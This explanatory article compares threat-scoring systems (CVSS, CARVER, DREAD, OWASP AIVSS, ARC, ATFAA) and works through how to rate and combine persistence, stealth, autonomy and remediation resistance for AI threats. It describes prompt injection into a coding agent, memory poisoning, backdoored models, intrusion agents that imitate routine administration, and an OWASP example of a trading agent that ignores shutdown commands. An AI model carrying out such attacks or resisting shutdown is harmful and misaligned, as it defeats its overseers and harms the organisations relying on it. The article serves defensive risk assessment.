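# Risk scores for AI threats: rating, weighting and combining persistence, stealth, autonomy and remediation resistance

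## What does a threat score measure?

A threat score shows how much attention a security threat deserves compared with other threats. An assessor rates the threat on several factors, and a formula combines the ratings into the score. Security teams have long scored software flaws this way, and AI developers now use a similar method to score attacks on their systems and the people who misuse them. For AI threats, the factors often include how long the threat lasts, how hard it is to detect, how far an AI system acts without a human, and how hard the threat is to remove.

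Teams score threats to decide which to deal with first, because they cannot deal with all of them at once. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,059 newly published software vulnerabilities for 2022 and 28,961 for 2023. It also cites a survey of more than 600 security professionals, 67% of whom felt they lacked the time to fix every vulnerability. Respondents asked for "a risk-based and prioritized list of actions".

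### CVSS, the standard score for software flaws

The best-known example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. In the current version, 4.0, an analyst describes one vulnerability using eleven Base metrics (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023). Five describe the attack: where the attacker can launch it from, whether the attacker must get past built-in defences, whether success depends on conditions such as winning a race between two processes, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. The other six describe the damage, with one metric each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, and another three for the same losses in other systems that the attack reaches.

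The result is a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, which FIRST's calculator derives from a table based on expert comparisons. The severity bands are Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). The organisation that runs the affected system can refine the Base score with a Threat metric, which records whether attackers have a working exploit, and with Environmental metrics, which describe its own network. If nobody supplies this information, the calculation uses worst-case values. The score also depends on the version of the standard. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the example of a flaw in the Node.js software that scores 7.3 (High) under version 3.1 and 5.4 (Medium) under version 4.0.

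### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

Severity is how bad the outcome would be if the threat succeeded. Likelihood is the chance that it succeeds within some period. Risk combines the two. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the extent to which an event threatens an organisation or person, typically as a function of the harm and the likelihood. Priority is how soon a threat should get attention relative to others, which also depends on factors such as what a repair costs and who is free to do it.

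Severity, risk and repair priority can rank the same flaws differently. In an invented example, an attack through flaw A would cost a company $1,000,000 and has a 1% chance of happening this year, while an attack through flaw B would cost $50,000 and has a 50% chance. A is more severe. Expected loss, one common measure of risk, is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 for A and 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000 for B, so B carries the greater risk. But if repairing A takes an afternoon and $500, while repairing B requires a new system at $100,000, a sensible team would probably still repair A first.

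A reader can't tell from a bare "8" which of these quantities it measures, and people have read CVSS scores in all four ways. Officially, CVSS measures severity. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring page of the US National Vulnerability Database, says CVSS is "not a measure of risk", and FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 also says it should not be used alone to assess risk. INCIBE nevertheless explains the 0 to 10 score as showing whether vulnerabilities "represent a low to critical risk". The payment card industry uses the score to set priorities. FIRST notes that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. The score can also reflect likelihood through the Threat metric, which FIRST describes as a measure of how likely an attack is and which lowers the score when no exploit is known.

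People misread these scores partly because the meaning of the number changes as analysts add information. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device. The flaw has a Base score of 9.3, but its score drops to 8.7 when the device is placed behind a firewall, because the device is harder to reach. An attacker who got through could still do as much damage. The guide describes this kind of refinement as a move from "worst-case severity to a risk estimate", but both scores use the same scale and severity bands. FIRST asks publishers to label scores by the metrics used (CVSS-B for Base metrics alone, CVSS-BTE when Threat and Environmental metrics are included), which helps if the label stays with the number.

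A high score can reflect missing information. When a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving details, NVD assumes the worst case for every metric and assigns a score of 10.0.

Other systems are designed to give one of the neighbouring quantities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) assigns a priority label (Track, Track*, Attend or Act) instead of a number. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a research score called the Exploitability Index on the same 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, published over four months. They found very low correlation among the four systems and little agreement about which vulnerabilities belonged at the top of the list. Some disagreement is to be expected, since the most severe vulnerabilities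 aren't necessarily the most likely to be exploited. But that can't explain all of it, because EPSS and the Exploitability Index are both meant to measure the likelihood of exploitation.

### The four factors

Persistence is how long a threat keeps its effect or foothold, for example across sessions, restarts or updates. If an attacker slips a false document into the files that a company's AI assistant searches, the document can mislead the assistant whenever a question retrieves it, for months if nobody removes it. If a system stores nothing between chats, a malicious instruction in a single chat has no effect once that chat ends.

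Stealth is how hard the threat is to detect with the monitoring in place. A coding assistant under an attacker's influence might add a flaw that passes every test and looks like an ordinary mistake. A team with a good code scanner could catch a flaw that a team without one would miss, so a stealth rating depends on both the threat and the defender's monitoring.

Autonomy is how much the AI system involved does without a human approving each step. An assistant that drafts a command for an engineer to read and run has little autonomy, while an agent that writes the command, runs it, reads the error message and tries again has a lot. The system may belong to the attacker or be the victim's own agent acting on an attacker's instructions.

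Remediation resistance is how hard it is to remove a known threat and restore the system to a trusted state. An administrator can revoke a stolen access key in minutes. A harmful behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned training data is harder to remove because there is no single line to delete. The developer may have to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy, then establish that the copy is clean. Remediation resistance differs from persistence, which is how long the threat lasts. For example, a false note in an assistant's memory might go unnoticed for a year but take ten seconds to erase.

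A score made only of these four factors describes how difficult a threat would be to contain. This is narrower than severity or risk, because none of the factors covers how much is at stake if the attack works or how often anyone attempts it. A false note in a recipe assistant's memory and one in a payments assistant's memory could receive identical ratings. To estimate risk, an assessor has to add likelihood and damage from somewhere else.

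### Earlier scores with similar factors

CVSS only partly covers these properties. Version 4.0 includes optional Supplemental metrics, among them Automatable (whether an attacker can automate an attack across many targets), Recovery (whether a system recovers by itself, needs a user's help or cannot recover) and Vulnerability Response Effort. These three are close to autonomy and remediation resistance, but FIRST specifies that no Supplemental metric changes the score. No metric measures how hard an attack is to detect. Persistence appears only in the availability metric, where the value High covers both outages that end when the attack stops and outages that continue afterward.

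A closer precedent, from outside computing, is CARVER, a method for choosing which targets to attack. Defenders use it to see their own facilities as an attacker would. The US Food and Drug Administration's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) applies it to the food supply. A team of experts agrees on a rating from 1 to 10 for each of seven attributes: criticality, accessibility, recuperability, vulnerability, effect, recognizability and "shock", the combined health, psychological and economic impact on the nation. The team then adds the ratings for each point in the production chain and protects the points with the highest totals first. Recuperability is close to remediation resistance, except that it describes the target rather than the threat. Its rating rises with recovery time: 3 or 4 for one to three months, 5 or 6 for three to six months, 7 or 8 for six months to a year, and 9 or 10 for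 anything longer.

In DREAD, a method developed at Microsoft in the early 2000s, an assessor rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and usually averages the five ratings. Damage and affected users relate to severity and the other three mostly to likelihood, so the average mixes the two. Discoverability rates how easily an attacker can find the flaw, so it isn't the opposite of stealth, which concerns how easily a defender can find the attack.

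The risk priority number comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to predict how a product or process might fail. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a number between 1 and 1,000. A high detection rating means that existing checks would probably miss the fault, so the rating rises with stealth. Critics have objected strongly to the multiplication, but the idea of scoring a hidden fault as worse than a visible one applies directly to AI threats.

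It is less clear how well the general-purpose scores suit AI threats. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied DREAD, CVSS, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating to 56 attacks on language models. The attacks ranged from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, to backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. They note that many prompt injections are easy to carry out, while a backdoor may take more skill and do lasting damage. Yet the scores varied little between attacks, although systems with more generally worded factors separated them better. The result deserves some caution. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged and rounded ratings from three language models, then reviewed them by hand, and averaging by itself tends to reduce differences.

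### What kind of number is a rating?

The arithmetic that a rating allows depends on its type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types in 1946, and his terms are still in common use.

A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds, as blood groups and bus route numbers do. Route 40 is not more of anything than route 20. An ordinal scale puts levels in order, but the distances between them are unknown. If runners finish a race first, second and third, you can't tell from the placings alone whether a second or a minute separated them. On an interval scale the distances are meaningful, but zero is a convention. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram bag.

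Security data include all four types of scale. The type of a software weakness is nominal, SSVC's priority labels are ordinal, the calendar date of a disclosure is interval, and an EPSS probability is ratio, since 0.4 is twice the chance of 0.2. An assessor can also convert data from one type to another, as with recuperability in CARVER. Recovery time in months is on a ratio scale, but converting it to a rating from 1 to 10 keeps the order and loses the distances between values, because recoveries of thirteen months and ten years both get the top rating.

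Ratings of persistence, stealth, autonomy and remediation resistance are ordinal. A stealth rating of 3 is worse than a 2, and a 2 is worse than a 1, but the two steps may or may not be equal. Replacing the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 0, 1, 5 and 20 would preserve the same information about order. A glossary from InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reserves the term "quantitative risk assessment" for numbers whose meaning and proportions hold both inside and outside the assessment, a standard these ratings do not meet.

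### Four invented threats

The four threats below and their ratings are invented examples for comparing different scoring methods on the same numbers. Each factor is rated from 0 to 3, where 3 is worst. The last column is the plain sum, the simplest additive score, which weights every factor equally and has a maximum of 12.

| Threat | Persistence | Stealth | Autonomy | Remediation resistance | Sum |
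|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory entry | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| One-off injection into an autonomous coding agent | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Backdoored model | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Self-directed intrusion agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The poisoned memory entry is a false note that an assistant loads in every later session. It sits among hundreds of genuine notes, and the user still approves most actions. Cleaning up means also tracing other notes that the assistant derived from it.

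The one-off injection is a hidden instruction in a file that a coding agent reads once. It lasts only until the task ends and shows up in the command log, but the agent carries it out without any approval. The team then has to undo one change and replace a password.

The backdoor is stored in the model's parameters, so it survives every restart, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The model only answers questions and takes no actions of its own, and the fix is to replace it.

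The self-directed intrusion agent is an attacker's AI system that breaks into a network. It leaves footholds that survive a restart but not a full rebuild, imitates routine administration, consults its operator only before major steps, and forces defenders to rebuild several machines.

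## How are persistence, stealth, autonomy and remediation resistance rated?

Each rating of the four invented threats is based on a sentence or two of description. A second assessor could read the same description and justify giving the poisoned memory entry a 3 for stealth instead of a 2 equally well. A rubric leaves less room for such disagreement because it ties each level to something the assessor can check. Several frameworks for AI agents now contain rubrics, but many of their levels describe the agent under attack rather than the threat, which is what the four factors describe.

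### Persistence

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents. Version 0.8 starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten properties of the agent, each of which an assessor rates 0, 0.5 or 1. One of the ten is persistence, the ability to keep memory or state across sessions. An agent without memory gets 0, one that remembers only within a session gets 0.5, and one with a long-term memory store gets 1.

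*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes nearly the same levels for companies that want to sort their own agents into three risk tiers. ARC has twelve dimensions, each with levels from 1 to 3. On persistence, a stateless agent gets 1, an agent with session-based memory gets 2 and an agent with long-term memory gets 3.

These levels are easy to establish. The configuration usually shows whether an agent has a memory store. An assessor can settle doubtful cases quickly by telling the agent an invented fact, closing the session and asking for the fact in a new one.

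The test establishes how the agent works, but a threat can last much longer or shorter than the agent's memory. If the backdoored model stores nothing between chats, it gets the lowest persistence rating under both rubrics, even though the backdoor survives every restart. The coding agent that suffers the one-off injection may well have long-term memory for unrelated reasons. It would then get the highest rating, even though the injection ended with the task.

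Both rubrics leave out the other places where a threat can survive, such as a model's parameters, a stolen password or a scheduled job on a server. They also leave out how long a threat lasts, so an agent that runs for three weeks in a single session gets the middle level, while an agent whose long-term notes expire after a day gets the top one.

Other writers use "persistence" to mean how long an event's consequences last. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, plots the severity and persistence of twelve scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, with economic impact as a stand-in for direct measurement. Its persistence scale ends at permanent outcomes, such as human extinction. In this sense, a one-minute attack that deletes the only copy of an archive is highly persistent.

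A rubric could rate the persistence of the threat itself by the last in a series of resets that it survives. The assessor plants a harmless version, then ends the session, restarts the system, installs an update and rebuilds the system from scratch, checking after each step whether the effect is still there.

### Autonomy

AIVSS rates autonomy by whether the agent can carry out actions without human approval. The rating is 0 if a human is always in the loop, 0.5 if the agent acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical paths, and 1 if it acts alone in production or critical systems.

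Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use five levels. Their scheme is for banks and other financial institutions that keep an inventory of the models they run, and it grades what human reviewers do:

1. A person approves every action.
2. A person can step in, but the action goes ahead after a waiting period.
3. A person reviews combined logs of the agent's actions once a day.
4. The agent passes exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
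5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

The two scales can rank the same agents in opposite orders because AIVSS grades where an agent may act alone, while Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale grades how soon a person checks its actions. Suppose one agent writes code in a sandbox and nobody ever reviews its individual actions, while another issues refunds in a live payment system and a manager reads the log every evening. AIVSS gives the coding agent 0.5 and the refund agent 1, but Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale gives the coding agent 5 and the refund agent 3.

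The evidence for either rating is in the permission settings and the action log. An assessor can list the types of action the agent can take, mark those that need approval, and check in the log whether approval came before each action of those types. The log also shows the delay between an action and its review.

Neither scale measures how carefully people review the agent's commands. An engineer who approves two hundred commands a day may read very few of them, and the agent still gets the lowest rating on both scales. An evaluator can test the review by inserting an obviously wrong command into the queue and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

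The scales also fit an attacker's system poorly. The self-directed intrusion agent consults its operator before major steps, which resembles level 4 of the five-level scale. But the operator is the attacker, so this review doesn't protect the victim. It is still worth rating because it limits how fast the attack can move and how many victims one operator can handle. Defenders rarely see the attacker's settings and have to infer them from traces such as the pace of commands and the length of pauses.

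### Stealth

The clearest rubric for stealth is in ATFAA, a catalogue of nine threats to AI agents from *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025). Narajala and Narayan built the catalogue from a literature review, theoretical analysis and a review by seven experts. They rate each threat on likelihood, impact and "detection difficulty", which is how hard the attack is to detect with typical security monitoring.

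| Detection difficulty | What it takes to detect the attack |
|---|---|
| Low | Standard monitoring tools, logs or security controls will probably do it |
| Medium | A general anomaly alert may go off, but someone has to investigate to confirm the attack |
| High | Specialised tools or analysis for AI systems, often after a long delay |
| Extreme | Deep analysis or forensics, because the attack otherwise looks like normal operation |

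Narajala and Narayan rate attacks that use up an agent's computing resources as Low and memory poisoning as Extreme. They rate the hijacking of an agent's reasoning as "Severe", a term from their impact scale that isn't one of the four levels here, so it is unclear whether they meant High or Extreme. They describe the framework as primarily theoretical and leave tests against live systems to later work, so the ratings are informed guesses about what monitoring would catch.

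A team can test stealth instead of guessing it by running a harmless copy of the attack on its own system, without warning the people who watch the alerts, and recording whether anyone notices and how long it takes. The result may differ from the published rating because ATFAA assumes typical monitoring. The stealth scale also combines the tools needed to detect an attack with the time detection takes, so an attack that only a specialised tool can detect, but within seconds, doesn't fit neatly into any level.

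AIVSS has no factor for detection. The closest is opacity, which covers whether people can audit the agent's decisions. Opacity is rated 0 for full traceability, 0.5 for partial logs and "black box" reasoning, and 1 for low visibility, when nobody can trace why the agent took an action.

Opacity and stealth often differ. An agent that deletes a customer database shows low stealth, because everyone notices within minutes, but high opacity, because the team may never learn why it did so. If an agent under an attacker's influence sends a monthly report to one extra address, opacity is low because the log contains the instruction, the reason and the recipient. Stealth is still high, since the entry resembles all the others and nobody looks at it.

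The boundary between 0.5 and 1 for opacity is also hard to apply to language models. Reasoning that nobody can inspect scores 0.5 and an action that nobody can explain scores 1, but an agent whose reasoning can't be inspected will usually also take actions that can't be explained. OWASP gives opacity a 1 in all ten of its worked examples, which cover each of its main categories of agent risk, so the factor raises every score without helping to distinguish one threat from another.

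### Remediation resistance

AIVSS, ARC and ATFAA have no rating for how hard a threat is to remove once detected. The closest dimension in ARC is reversibility, which has three levels: fully reversible, partially reversible, and irreversible or cascading. It applies to the agent's actions rather than to the threat that caused them. For example, a bank can fully reverse a fraudulent payment while the false note that caused it stays in the agent's memory.

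*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which introduces a severity scale for the actions of tool-using agents, also treats reversibility as a property of an action but uses a sharper test. An action is reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. Creating a draft that the user can discard is reversible, but deleting something from a store with no version history is not. Two assessors who know the software should nearly always agree, and a program can apply the rubric to a record of the agent's actions.

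The optional CVSS metrics come somewhat closer. According to CERT/CC's *Recovery*, the Recovery metric covers only the performance and availability of services, so it doesn't measure whether the attacker is still there. A server that restarts by itself after a crash gets the best rating even if the attacker's program restarts with it. INCIBE describes Vulnerability Response Effort as the difficulty of an initial response, and the security company Rapid7 (2023) lists its levels as low, moderate and high. NVD doesn't assess either metric, so analysts can't look up the ratings there.

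The most direct scale comes from ordinary incident response. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which the US cybersecurity agency put into effect in 2017, require federal agencies to estimate the time and resources they need to recover from an incident:

| Recoverability | Condition |
|---|---|
| Regular | The agency can predict the recovery time and has the resources it needs |
| Supplemented | The agency can predict the recovery time but needs additional resources |
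| Extended | The agency can't predict the recovery time and needs additional resources and outside help |
| Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible, for example because someone has published stolen sensitive data |

An agency can support its choice with a recovery plan, a staff list and a date. But these levels depend on the victim as well as the threat. Rebuilding forty machines may be Regular for a large department and Extended for a small one. A recovery that will predictably take six months with existing staff is still Regular, whereas it would score toward the upper end of the CARVER method's recuperability scale. The top level covers damage that outlasts the threat. If an intruder publishes medical records, the incident is Not recoverable even if the agency then shuts the intruder out within ten minutes.

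AIVSS has a mitigation factor, but it rates the defences around the agent rather than how hard a threat is to remove. It multiplies the whole score by 1 if existing controls are absent or weak, by 0.83 if they are partial, and by 0.67 if they are strong, meaning validated and effective under real conditions. If a company ran an assistant with a poisoned memory and a backdoored model behind the same well-tested controls, both threats would get 0.67, although cleaning the memory takes a search through some notes and fixing the model means replacing it. The controls that lower the score may not help with removal. For example, a filter that blocks most malicious documents has no effect on a false note that already got past it.

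In its catalogue of risks, OWASP warns of missing emergency shutdown controls and of agents that resist termination. It describes a financial trading agent that ignores shutdown commands until staff disconnect it from the network by hand. However, none of the ten factors rates how hard an agent is to stop. An assessor could record the missing shutdown control under mitigation, but this would not change the score, because absent controls get a factor of 1, which is also the default.

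### How definitions drift in the AIVSS examples

OWASP's ten worked examples give a reason for every rating. Several of those reasons describe a different property from the one in the rubric.

| Example | Rating | Reason given | What the reason describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain attack | Persistence 0.5 | The backdoor lasts for the agent's operational lifetime | How long the threat lasts |
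| Untraceable agents | Persistence 0.5 | Gaps in the logs last until someone patches the defect | How long a defect lasts |
| Access violation | Persistence 1 | Administrator credentials carried over from an earlier session | Retained access |
| Deepfake impersonation | Persistence 0 | A single deepfake interaction needs no memory across sessions | What the attack requires |
| Deepfake impersonation | Opacity 1 | The attacker designed the deception to be undetectable | Stealth |
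| Poisoned memory | Opacity 1 | The agent can't see where its retrieved text came from | What the agent knows |
| Goal manipulation | Autonomy 0.5 | The attacker has to keep interacting with the agent | The attacker's effort |

The access violation rating is the easiest to defend. OWASP's general definition covers "memory or state", and retained credentials are a kind of state, though the levels mention only memory. The supply chain rating is harder to defend, because a level of 0.5 stands for memory that ends with the session. A backdoor that lasts as long as the agent should be rated 1 if persistence means duration, and its lifetime is irrelevant if persistence means memory.

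In the goal manipulation example, an attacker slowly steers a long-running assistant over many conversations. The assessor lowered autonomy to 0.5 because the manipulation needs ongoing human interaction. Under the rubric, human involvement lowers the rating when a person has to approve the agent's actions, but the human here is the attacker, who isn't approving actions for the company.

Shifts of this size can move a threat into a different severity band. The goal manipulation example has a final score of 7.1, which is High. If the assessor had rated opacity 0.5 instead of 1, for instance because the company kept partial logs, the final score would have been 6.7, which is Medium.

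The factors' names may be part of the cause. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, applies the older version 0.5 of AIVSS to 48 threats and lists that version's ten factors. The list has "memory use" where version 0.8 has "persistence". An assessor would hesitate to rate a gap in the logs under "memory use", but might rate it under "persistence" because the gap persists in the everyday sense. An assessor could misread "opacity" in the same way, since a convincing deepfake is opaque to its victim.

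Drift also occurs when the rubric is clear and the assessor stays on the subject. Liu and colleagues rate agents that handle transactions a 2 for persistence, though they say these agents can use account history retained across sessions. Their own rubric gives memory that lasts across sessions a 3, and elsewhere they say that a knowledge assistant with such memory would get the higher rating. ARC puts an agent in the highest risk tier if any dimension is 3, so a 3 for persistence would move transaction agents up from the middle tier, where Liu and colleagues place them. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users who interpret the rubric differently will get different results.

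Inconsistent definitions do the most damage when a team compares threats. If persistence means the agent's memory in one row and the lifetime of a backdoor in the next, a ranking that uses both rows compares different quantities. It helps to define in the rubric what each rating measures, such as "how long the threat lasts if nobody removes it" or "how long the agent keeps its memory".

### One fact counted several times

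The factors are related even when they are clearly defined. A team can remove a threat only after finding it, so a threat that is hard to see tends to last longer. A threat that lasts longer has more time to spread to backups and other systems, which makes it harder to remove. Poor records help a threat hide and make it difficult to establish what the threat has changed.

The memory poisoning threat in ATFAA shows how one design choice can raise several ratings. In Narajala and Narayan's example, an attacker plants a false exception to a security rule in an agent's knowledge base. The agent wrongly classes an unauthorised login as permitted and records that judgement in its own log. When it later consults the log, it finds support for the false rule. Because the agent is designed to treat its own conclusions as evidence, the error lasts, looks like ordinary operation and resists correction.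 An assessor could reasonably rate the threat high for persistence, stealth and remediation resistance.

The effect on a sum can be large. The poisoned memory entry, one of the four invented threats, has ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 8. Suppose the company begins to record where each note came from and which later notes the assistant derived from it. The false note becomes easier to spot, so stealth falls to 1. The derived notes become easier to trace, so remediation resistance also falls to 1. An assessor may then lower persistence to 2, reasoning that the note will survive for weeks instead of months. This single change in record-keeping would lower the total by three points to 5, the same as the one-off injection.

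Some of that reduction is legitimate, because finding a threat and cleaning up after it are separate pieces of work, and better records make both easier. The lower persistence rating is suspect, because the assessor derived it from the lower stealth rating. The note itself has not changed, and if nobody reads the new records, it will last as long as before.

Assessors can prevent most of this by rating each factor on a fixed assumption about the others. They rate persistence as if nobody is looking for the threat, stealth as if the threat is active in the system now, and remediation resistance as if the team has just found it. Under these assumptions, the better records lower the poisoned memory entry from 8 to 6. The backdoored model keeps its three ratings of 3. All three result from the backdoor being in the model's parameters, but surviving a restart, staying hidden and resisting removal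 are different difficulties. Whoever designs the formula has to decide whether to count these related difficulties in full, because a rubric can't settle that.

Some frameworks define factors that overlap. Narayanan and Nagaraj score an agent's autonomy from 1 to 5 and its potential impact from 1 to 10. Their benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit decision system with no human confirmation. If a bank removes the approval step from such an agent, its autonomy rating goes up and its impact rating can go up too, although a bad trade would lose the same amount of money as before. Defining impact as the loss from an action that goes through would keep the two ratings separate.

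ARC rates autonomy twice, once as one of its twelve dimensions and once as a separate level from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user only observes. For the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the second scale adds no information, because every agent at L5 scores 3 on the autonomy dimension, every agent at L3 scores 2, and those at L1 or L2 score 1. Memory across sessions also appears twice in the rubric, under persistence and under "aggregation risk", which covers harm that builds up as an agent accumulates data.

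A team that has rated many threats can check its ratings for overlap. If stealth and persistence ratings rise and fall together for nearly every threat, either the two traits do occur together or the assessors are using one rating to guess the other. Reading the written reasons for a dozen ratings should show which is happening.

### A rubric tied to evidence

The AI frameworks offer the least guidance on remediation resistance, so the levels below show what a better rubric for it might look like. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* tests whether an operation exists that restores the state before a single action, and the levels extend this test to whole threats. They use the same 0 to 3 scale as the four invented threats. The assessor assumes that the team has just found the threat and chooses the highest level whose condition holds.

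| Level | Condition | Evidence | Invented threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ending the task or restarting the system removes the threat and leaves nothing to repair | After a restart the effect does not return, and the logs show no changed data and no exposed passwords | None |
| 1 | The team has a complete list of what the threat changed, and an operation exists to undo or replace each item | The list, with a successful undo or replacement for each item | One-off injection |
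| 2 | The team has to search for affected items, or rebuild part of the system from a copy it can show to be clean | A record of the search, or proof that the copy dates from before the attack | Poisoned memory entry; self-directed intrusion agent |
| 3 | The team has no copy that it can show to be clean and must retrain or replace the affected part, or it can't remove the threat at all | A failed attempt at removal, or an inventory that contains no verified copy | Backdoored model |

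Damage that remains after the threat has gone, such as leaked records, belongs in a rating of impact. Counting it under remediation resistance would repeat the problem with CISA's top level. The remediation resistance rating depends partly on the condition of the team's backups, because the same threat is easier to remove where clean copies exist. The rating therefore applies to one threat in one deployment, and a company can't just copy it from a supplier's report.

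Most of the evidence comes from practical tests. A team can plant a harmless note with a distinctive phrase in its assistant's memory, let the assistant work for a week, ask a colleague to remove every trace of the note, and then search for the phrase. A backdoored model is harder to test. If the team doesn't know the trigger, a model that behaves well in every trial may still contain the backdoor, so the team has to rely on evidence of where the replacement model came from.

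If nobody has tried to remove a threat, its remediation resistance rating is a forecast, and the assessor should write "not tested" beside it. The assessor could instead assume the worst, as NVD does for vulnerabilities without published details, but then readers can't distinguish a threat that a clean-up team failed to remove from one that nobody has examined.

Level 2 covers a wide range, from an afternoon of working through a list of notes to a month of rebuilding servers. More levels would help a little, but recording the hours of work next to the rating would help more, because hours are on a ratio scale and the rating isn't. The rating can also change while the threat stays the same. For example, remediation resistance falls from 3 to 2 if the company finds an archived copy of the backdoored model and can prove that the copy predates the poisoned training data.

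## Can ordinal ratings be added or multiplied?

A clear rubric helps two assessors pick the same level for a threat, but it doesn't define the distances between levels, which a sum depends on. The plain sums for the four invented threats treat the levels as equally spaced because their labels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, but that spacing doesn't come from any measurement.

### The relabelling argument

On an ordinal scale, all sets of labels that keep the levels in the same order are equally valid. If changing only the labels changes a ranking of threats, the ratings don't support that ranking, because the assessors' judgements haven't changed.

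| Threat | Sum with labels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Sum with labels 0, 1, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory entry | 8 | 14 |
| One-off injection | 5 | 7 |
| Backdoored model | 9 | 15 |
| Self-directed intrusion agent | 8 | 16 |

The backdoored model ranks first with the usual labels, but the intrusion agent ranks first with the labels 0, 1, 4 and 5. A team could have a reason to prefer the second set. For example, it might find that the largest gap in remediation resistance is between undoing a known list of changes (level 1) and searching for unknown ones (level 2).

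The other labels reverse the ranking because the backdoored model has three 3s and a 0, while the intrusion agent has four 2s. The backdoored model is ahead by the step from 2 to 3 on three factors and behind by the distance from 0 to 2 on autonomy. Its total is higher if three times the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the distance from 0 to 2. With the usual labels, these amounts are 3 and 2, so the backdoored model ranks higher. With the other labels, they are 3 and 4, so the intrusion agent does.

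The tie at 8 between the poisoned memory entry and the intrusion agent is even more fragile, because it holds only if the step from 2 to 3 is exactly as large as the step from 1 to 2.

Taking an average instead of a sum doesn't help, since dividing every total by four leaves the order as it was.

### Products

Multiplication needs stronger assumptions than addition. These are the products of the same ratings under four sets of labels:

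| Threat | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory entry | 12 | 72 | 600 | 256 |
| One-off injection | 0 | 16 | 288 | 32 |
| Backdoored model | 0 | 64 | 648 | 512 |
| Self-directed intrusion agent | 16 | 81 | 625 | 256 |

With labels from 0 to 3, the backdoored model falls to joint last because its 0 for autonomy makes the product zero despite three ratings of 3. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this effect among 24 problems with ordinal risk ratings. A product of zero makes sense if the harm can't happen without the factor, as when an attack has no chance of occurring. But a backdoored model that only answers questions can still mislead people who rely on its answers.

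Starting the labels at 1 removes the zeros, but the backdoored model still comes third. If the labels start at 3, it comes first. The steps are equal in all three cases, so a team that could prove its levels were evenly spaced still wouldn't know which ranking to use. A sum doesn't have this problem, because starting the labels at 3 instead of 0 adds 12 to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged.

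The statistician Donald Wheeler writes in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) that addition makes sense only on an interval scale, and multiplication only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Clean-up time, for example, is on a ratio scale, so if a team multiplies it by another quantity, switching from hours to minutes makes every product 60 times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged.

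The last column of the table gives the same order as the plain sum, including the tie. This is because the labels 1, 2, 4 and 8 are powers of two, so multiplying them adds their exponents, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Whether to add or multiply ordinal ratings therefore depends on the labels used, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing the labels or the operation.

### The risk priority number

For decades, engineers have multiplied ordinal ratings of severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number. Wheeler points out that three ratings from 1 to 10 have 1,000 possible combinations but only 120 distinct products. Each product represents between one and 24 combinations.

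He examines the value 360, which fifteen combinations of ratings share. One combination, 10 × 9 × 4, describes a hazard that affects the safe operation of a vehicle without warning, occurs in about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being caught at the design stage. Another, 4 × 9 × 10, describes a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but that nobody can catch at that stage. Few engineers would treat the two as equally urgent.

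Using fewer levels doesn't solve the problem. One of Wheeler's clients switched to four levels, labelled 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations produced only 16 different scores. Labels also vary between standards. PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods*, a help page for engineering software, gives a maximum score of 1,000 with the usual scales and 10,000 with US military scales, because one of the three military scales runs to 100.

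Krisper also objects to the detection rating, because better detection can greatly lower the number without making the hazard less severe. This objection is weaker for a score of how hard a threat is to contain, which should include detection, than for a score of how much damage the threat does.

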